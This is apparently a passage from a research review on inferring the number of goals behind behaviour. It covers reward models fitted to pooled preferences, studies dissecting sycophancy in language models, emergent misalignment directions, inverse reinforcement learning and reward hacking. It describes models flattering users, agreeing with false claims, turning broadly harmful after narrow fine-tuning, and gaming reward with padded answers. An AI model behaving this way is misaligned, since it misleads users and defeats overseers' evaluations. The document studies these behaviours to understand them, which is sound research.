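A method can also predict behaviour better for reasons other than the number of goals it allows. Zhu and colleagues argue that mice switch goals abruptly. Their evidence is that their method, which models abrupt switches, predicted behaviour better than Ashwood and colleagues' method, which models gradual change. But in Zhu and colleagues' simulation, their method predicted better even when both methods had only one goal, so part of its advantage came from how it fits rewards.

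The case for a separate water-seeking goal in the labyrinth is stronger. In Ke and colleagues' results, segments assigned to the water intention consistently ended near visits to the port, although the method was not given the port's location. Still, the names make the intentions look more distinct than they are, because even under "explore", reaching the port from elsewhere had a reward of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

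Ashwood and colleagues found a "water" map only in thirsty mice, but the non-thirsty mice had no water port, so the groups differed in both thirst and access to water. A cleaner test would keep the port and satiate the mice. If water-seeking is a separate goal, water-seeking segments should then become rare while the rewards for home and exploration stay about the same.

### Pooling people with different goals

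Pooling choices from several people can also merge goals, as it did for the six chimpanzees. Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons, in which people see two answers and pick the better one. A reward model then learns a utility u for each answer, usually by assuming that people choose a over b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the model, such as who is choosing or what instructions they were given.

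Suppose a chatbot can give short, medium or long answers. Sixty per cent of people prefer shorter answers, and the other 40 per cent prefer longer ones. Everyone chooses consistently, and developers collect equally many comparisons of each pair. Fitting one utility to the pooled choices gives these predictions:

| Choice | First group (60%) | Second group (40%) | Pooled data | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
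| Short over medium | 100% | 0% | 60% | 57% |
| Medium over long | 100% | 0% | 60% | 57% |
| Short over long | 100% | 0% | 60% | 63% |

The fitted utility represents a mild preference for short answers, which nobody in either group has. A chatbot that maximised it would always give short answers, which 40 per cent of people like least. If the groups were equal in size, the fitted utility would be the same for all three lengths, much as the fixed reward implied indifference between food and water.

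Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a utility fitted in this way ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The ranking therefore ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and everyone values their favourite length at 10 and their least favourite at 0. If everyone values medium answers at 9, medium has the highest average value, 9 compared with 5 for each of the others. If everyone values medium answers at 1, medium has the lowest average, but people's comparisons are the same as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context.

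They also tested a real data set in which some people had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 52 per cent of the time. The figure was 4 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons and 25 per cent for one trained on both sets.

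Their remedy is to learn a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people judged the answer by different standards. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the combined data. Scoring answers by the low end of their range cut the preference for harmful answers to between 13 and 20 per cent, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But a wide range doesn't show how many standards people used, or who used which.

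To find that out, developers need several choices from each person. With only one comparison per person, the 60 per cent in the table could also come from people who all choose at random, with a 60 per cent chance of choosing the shorter answer. Developers could instead ask each person to compare short with medium and then medium with long. If there are two groups, 60 per cent will choose the shorter answer both times and 40 per cent the longer answer both times. If everyone is choosing at random in this way, 36 per cent will choose the shorter answer twice, 16 per cent will choose the longer answer twice, and 48 per cent will choose one of each. Sober's test for an inner state uses the same reasoning and also needs two responses from each animal.

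## One trait or several inside language models

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. It includes several habits, such as endorsing a wrong answer, praising the person who gave it and backing down when challenged. Researchers often measure sycophancy with a single score, or reduce it by adjusting a single direction in the model's activations. Both practices assume that one hidden variable causes all these habits. Experiments can test this assumption, as they can for thirst in rats.

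### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours in language models: sycophantic agreement, which is repeating a user's false claim; genuine agreement, which is repeating a true one; and sycophantic praise, which is flattering the user whether or not the claim is true. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and also answers 5, the reply is both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

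They used nine sets of simple arithmetic and factual questions. They kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so that ignorance could not explain a wrong reply. For each behaviour and each layer of the model, they then computed a direction:

w = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it).

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. In the middle layers, projecting a reply onto these directions separated the two kinds of agreement almost perfectly.

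Different directions are not enough to show different causes. Two kinds of reply can produce different activations simply because their contents differ, even if nothing later in the network uses the difference. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore also added each direction to the activations while the model was answering, which researchers call steering. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points:

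| Model | Direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

If a single trait produced all three behaviours, every direction that affected the trait would change them in the same proportions, as in the determinant test. Instead, each direction mainly changed its own behaviour, even after the researchers removed the other two behaviours' directions from the activations.

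This rules out a single trait, but it doesn't show that sycophantic agreement has a mechanism of its own. Suppose the model has one direction A for agreeing with the user and another, T, for giving a true answer. Apart from what all replies share, the average activation is A + T for genuine agreement, A for sycophantic agreement, T for a correct disagreement and zero for an incorrect one. If the four kinds of reply are equally common, the formula above gives ⅔(A − T) for sycophantic agreement and ⅔(A + T) for genuine agreement. If A and T are perpendicular and have lengths a and t, the cosine between the two results is

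(a² − t²)/(a² + t²).

The cosine similarity between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement is 1 where the model represents agreement but not truth, and falls to 0 as the truth signal becomes as strong as the agreement signal. Vennemeyer and colleagues found this pattern.

The same two features could explain the steering results. Without steering, the model agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Adding A − T would make it agree with false claims, but the two parts would have opposite effects on true claims. Subtracting A + T would make it reject true claims without making it accept false ones. "Sycophantic agreement" may therefore be a combination of two features, like "red square" in the example of coloured shapes. If agreement and truth just add together, then adding the average activations for genuine agreement and incorrect disagreement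 and subtracting those for the other two kinds of reply should give zero.

The evidence for separating praise from agreement is better, because praise varied independently of whether the claim was true. But the researchers inserted the praise into the replies, and they measured the effect of steering by having the model complete "you are" with an adjective. A general tendency to please people might show up only when the model chooses for itself whether to flatter, agree or do both.

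The effects were smaller on 2,451 harder questions about common misconceptions, even though the steering was eight times as strong as in the main experiment. The unsteered model agreed with false claims 49.8 per cent of the time. Adding the sycophantic direction raised this to 52.7 per cent, and subtracting it lowered it to 45.3 per cent. Agreement with true claims changed by at most 0.2 points. In longer conversations, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier. It also made the model change its position more often, but steering towards genuine agreement had almost as large an effect on how often it did so.

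Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with a single direction, but this could happen even if sycophancy is several traits. If some of the examples labelled "sycophantic" contain agreement and others contain praise, the difference in average activations between these and the other examples will point partly along the direction for agreement and partly along the one for praise. Adding this difference to the model's activations will then change both behaviours, even if they have nothing else in common.

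### Three reasons to agree

A model might also agree with users for several reasons. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) proposed three "modes" of sycophancy, based on warmth, a wish for approval and fear of conflict. They wrote a paragraph describing a person of each kind, plus one describing a neutral person, and had Gemma-2-9B play all four in 948 situations involving social pressure.

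The replies were hard to tell apart. A language model judging from the text alone identified the right description 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among the five options. (The fifth option was a deliberately blunt person.) But linear probes on Gemma's activations identified the mode perfectly in every layer examined, starting with layer 14.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the probes learned from thousands of labelled examples and the judge had none. A probe could also have perfectly separated the training set of about 3,000 examples even with random labels. The activations have 3,584 dimensions, and a flat boundary there can split up to 3,585 points in any way, unless the points line up in some special way. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the probes on situations outside the training set. However, each mode used the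 same paragraph in every situation, so the probes only had to recognise which of four paragraphs Gemma had read.

As a control, they wrote 60 new scenarios without these paragraphs, 20 for each mode. The table shows how well probes identified the three modes in the new scenarios, where guessing would give 33 per cent:

| Probe trained on | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Other new scenarios | 96.7% | 100% |
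| Original prompts | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| Original prompts, after rescaling both sets | 58.3% | 81.7% |

High dimensionality doesn't explain the result in the first row. Jain and colleagues reduced the activations to 30 dimensions and compared the probe with 2,000 others trained on shuffled labels, none of which did as well. But the scenarios for each mode had a different subject. For warmth, someone vulnerable wanted reassurance; for approval, promotion or recognition was possible; for fear of conflict, the other person was hostile. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting distress, promotion or anger. The researchers don't report how well a classifier could do using only the scenario text.

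A probe that works on both sets of prompts is better evidence of a shared internal state, because the two sets share little wording. Transfer between them was no better than guessing in most layers until the researchers rescaled each set to its own average and spread. It then reached 81.7 per cent in layer 22, but only 45 to 65 per cent in the other five. This success could still come from shared subject matter, since the paragraph about fear of conflict and the scenarios with a hostile person both involve conflict.

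The causal evidence is weaker here than in the study of agreement and praise. Removing up to 32 directions for a mode had less than 7 per cent of the effect of deleting the layer's whole output. Jain and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, which is possible because backup components can hide a real effect. Adding eight directions to a neutral run recovered 98 per cent of the change for approval, 86 per cent for warmth and 40 per cent for fear of conflict, although the last two figures varied greatly between situations. These results do not show that one mode can change while the others stay the same. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tried to steer the model from one mode to another.

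Several of their results suggest that the modes have much in common. All three moved the activations in nearly the same main directions, which accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation. Of 96 attention heads, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other two, and none mattered specifically for approval or fear of conflict. The data seem to fit one shared tendency with some variations at least as well as three separate traits.

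### One direction behind broad misalignment

A single direction has better explained emergent misalignment. When developers train a model further on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, it can begin to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how Soligo and colleagues found a common direction in 2025 by computing a difference in average activations for models trained on different harmful datasets. The resulting directions mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another, and intervening on them could increase or reduce misalignment.

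This is a good argument for merging, because one variable accounts for harmful answers on many subjects and in several models, and the interventions show that it affects behaviour. But according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), all of these models started from the same released model, so the convergence may depend on that starting point. In one experiment, removing the direction from the fine-tuning update itself reduced misalignment only from 17 to 13 per cent. Soligo and colleagues acknowledged that the full representation might have more dimensions.

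Li and colleagues tested a wider range of training data. They also rewrote some datasets in another format while keeping the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer code. The table gives the average cosine between the directions:

| Model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
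| Qwen | Medical advice and medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Each direction can be modelled as the sum of a shared part and a part specific to its dataset, with all these parts perpendicular. If the specific parts are equally long, the cosine between two directions is the shared part's fraction of each one's squared length. The directions for medical and financial advice would then share 77 per cent of their squared length, and those for medical advice and insecure code would share none. Format seems to matter more than content, since bad medical advice was closer to odd tastes in music than to the same medical advice written as code.

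A cosine near zero could also result from a poor estimate, because a model that rarely gives harmful answers provides little data for computing its direction. An intervention on Olmo makes this explanation less likely. Removing a direction that was just noise should have little effect, but removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice significantly increased misalignment. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced it.

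Li and colleagues also found that harmful answers became less common as prompts became less similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.73. They take this as evidence against the idea that training gives the model an evil persona, since instructing a model to act evil produced no such trend. The trend is weaker evidence against a single direction, which could be more active on prompts that resemble the training data. For three of the four datasets, prompts closer to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which may have left more room for a harmful answer.

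The cosines and the intervention are therefore the main reasons to limit the single-direction explanation to models trained on data in similar formats. Even among these models, different attention heads could produce the same direction in each model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) treats this as a separate question and distinguishes finding heads in the same places from showing that they have the same function.

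### Fitting a few goals to a model's answers

Many users can't see a model's activations and have to infer its goals from its answers. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inferred language models' goals this way, using a cognitive model that psychologists developed for polite human speech. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake and asks what the speaker thought of it. The speaker privately rates it from one to five stars, and the language model chooses the speaker's reply from eight remarks, such as "not amazing".

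The method assumes that the speaker chooses remark u with probability proportional to

exp(α[ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × presentation]).

Information measures how well the listener could infer the true rating from the remark, and kindness is the rating the listener would infer on average. Presentation measures how well the remark conveys a chosen balance, φ, between being informative and being kind. The researchers infer φ, the weights on these three terms, and α, which sets how consistently the speaker picks the best remark. Only the weights' relative sizes matter, because α multiplies all of them.

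In an invented case, a speaker with no concern for presentation can call a one-star cake either "terrible" or "amazing". A listener who hears "terrible" thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the cake has one star and expects 1.2 stars on average. A listener who hears "amazing" puts that chance at 1 per cent and expects 4.7 stars. "Terrible" therefore scores 4.38 higher on information (the difference between the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.01) and 3.5 lower on kindness. The speaker will usually say "terrible" if information has more than 44 per cent of the total weight.

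Suppose a chatbot cares only about information in 60 per cent of conversations and only about kindness in the rest. If it always chooses the remark that better serves its current goal, it will say "terrible" 60 per cent of the time. With α fixed at 1, the method would infer that information has about 50 per cent of the weight, merging two goals that the chatbot never combines.

In the real experiment, turning on a small amount of reasoning raised φ by 0.23, towards information. Telling the models to make someone feel good lowered φ and the weights on information and kindness, but raised the weight on presentation. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern is a sign of sycophancy, with the models putting more weight on seeming kind than on making the listener feel good. But both goals favour kind remarks, so telling them apart depends heavily on the assumed formula.

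The fitted values predicted new data with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random values, so the weights capture something about the answers. A comparison with versions that had one, two or four goals would have given more evidence about the number of goals. The data could support more goals, because eight remarks for each of five ratings give 35 independent frequencies. Murthy and colleagues say that other goals might describe language models better. The method can't discover those goals and would absorb their effects into the existing weights.

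### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Two other methods look for an unknown reward instead of weighting known goals. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of answers, one from an ordinary language model and one from a version trained to be less toxic. They then looked for a reward that scores the second answer higher. Their method pays extra attention to "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It has one component for all pairs and another for failures:

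R(answer) = R_all(answer) + R_failures(answer).

The method adds what look like two objectives into one score. In the linear version, adding the two lists of weights gives an ordinary single-component reward. Patel and colleagues leave trade-offs between several objectives to future work.

They also prove that stricter requirements on failures reduce the set of possible rewards. In one version, the preferred answer must normally score at least M higher than the other. For failures, the margin must be at least M′, which is larger. But multiplying any reward that meets the ordinary requirement by M′/M makes it meet the stricter one. The stricter requirement therefore rules out no ranking of answers and makes the reward no more identifiable up to harmless rescaling, though it may still help training find a better reward.

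The experiments suggest that it helps in practice. Retraining a model with the inferred reward reduced the share of toxic answers to about 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4 per cent for the true reward. The version that needed no toxicity labels was the best classifier. The paper also describes that version as closest to the true reward, but its results show the standard method was closer, at a distance of 0.71 compared with 0.82. The true reward was the score from a single toxicity classifier, so the experiments could not test whether the method would merge several objectives.

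Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, infer a reward by comparing a language model before and after training on human preferences. They train a network to pick the later model's answer from a set that also contains four answers from the earlier one. In theory, the reward for an answer is proportional to

log(probability after training / probability before training),

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They tested the method on models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. It was lowest for ArmoRM, which combines several objectives, but one case among five is only a hint that several objectives are harder to recover.

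A close match doesn't show that a model has a single objective. Like the trivial estimator, the formula restates behaviour as a reward, so it would give a single reward even for a chatbot that switches between honesty and flattery.

Beigi and colleagues then use a sparse autoencoder to split the reward into features with fixed weights. They look for features that contribute unusually heavily to known examples of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without giving a good answer. For one model that wrote needlessly long answers, they found 22 such features, which they grouped into elaboration, repetition, caveats and padding. The features help detect and reduce the problem, but they don't show whether the model has one habit of writing too much, or four, or 22, because the count depends on the autoencoder's dictionary and on how the features are grouped. The method also needs about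 100 to 500 examples of each kind of hacking, so it may miss a kind that nobody has noticed.

The three methods differ in how many objectives they allow:

| Method | Objectives it can represent | What it could not find |
|---|---|---|
| Murthy and colleagues | Three, chosen in advance | A fourth goal, or a switch between goals within one condition |
| Patel and colleagues | One reward | Separate objectives and the trade-offs between them |
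| Beigi and colleagues | One reward, divided into many features | Which features belong to the same objective, or a switch between objectives |

### What behaviour implies for new situations

Even complete knowledge of an AI's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation, because its choice also depends on what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* illustrates this with a medical AI that wants as many patients as possible to recover. It knows exactly how well two treatments work for its current patients, 40 per cent of whom have a certain level of blood pressure. The AI will now treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. Two sets of beliefs fit everything it has done so far:

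| Patients | Recover with treatment A | Recover with treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients at that level | 50% | 100% |
| Other current patients | 33% | 33% |
| Everyone on the drug, first set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone on the drug, second set of beliefs | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first set of beliefs will choose B for patients on the drug, and one with the second will choose A. The records can't distinguish the two sets of beliefs, because they don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond if their blood pressure changed.

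The paper derives the exact condition for ruling out a choice. In this example, suppose a share p of current patients already have the new blood pressure, and B's recovery rate among them is higher than A's by g. In the worst case, A cures all the other patients after the change and B cures none of them. An observer can therefore rule out A only if

p × g > 1 − p.

Here g is 0.5, so more than two-thirds of current patients would need to have the new blood pressure already. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and the observer doesn't know how the AI interprets this, the observer can't rule out any choice.

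These results assume that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise. If the AI has learned a different goal, and the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to recovery, the observer can infer nothing from past behaviour about the AI's choice in the new situation. In the original example, B's advantage over A by the AI's own measure of success could then be as low as −1. If the observer knows that this measure is positive at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient recovers, the lowest possible value is −0.64. If the AI's goal is recovery itself, it is −0.4.

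An observer can narrow the range by watching the AI in more environments, provided the AI learns the true effects of its choices there. For the medical AI, the most informative records would come from patients whose doctors had already fixed their blood pressure at the new level.
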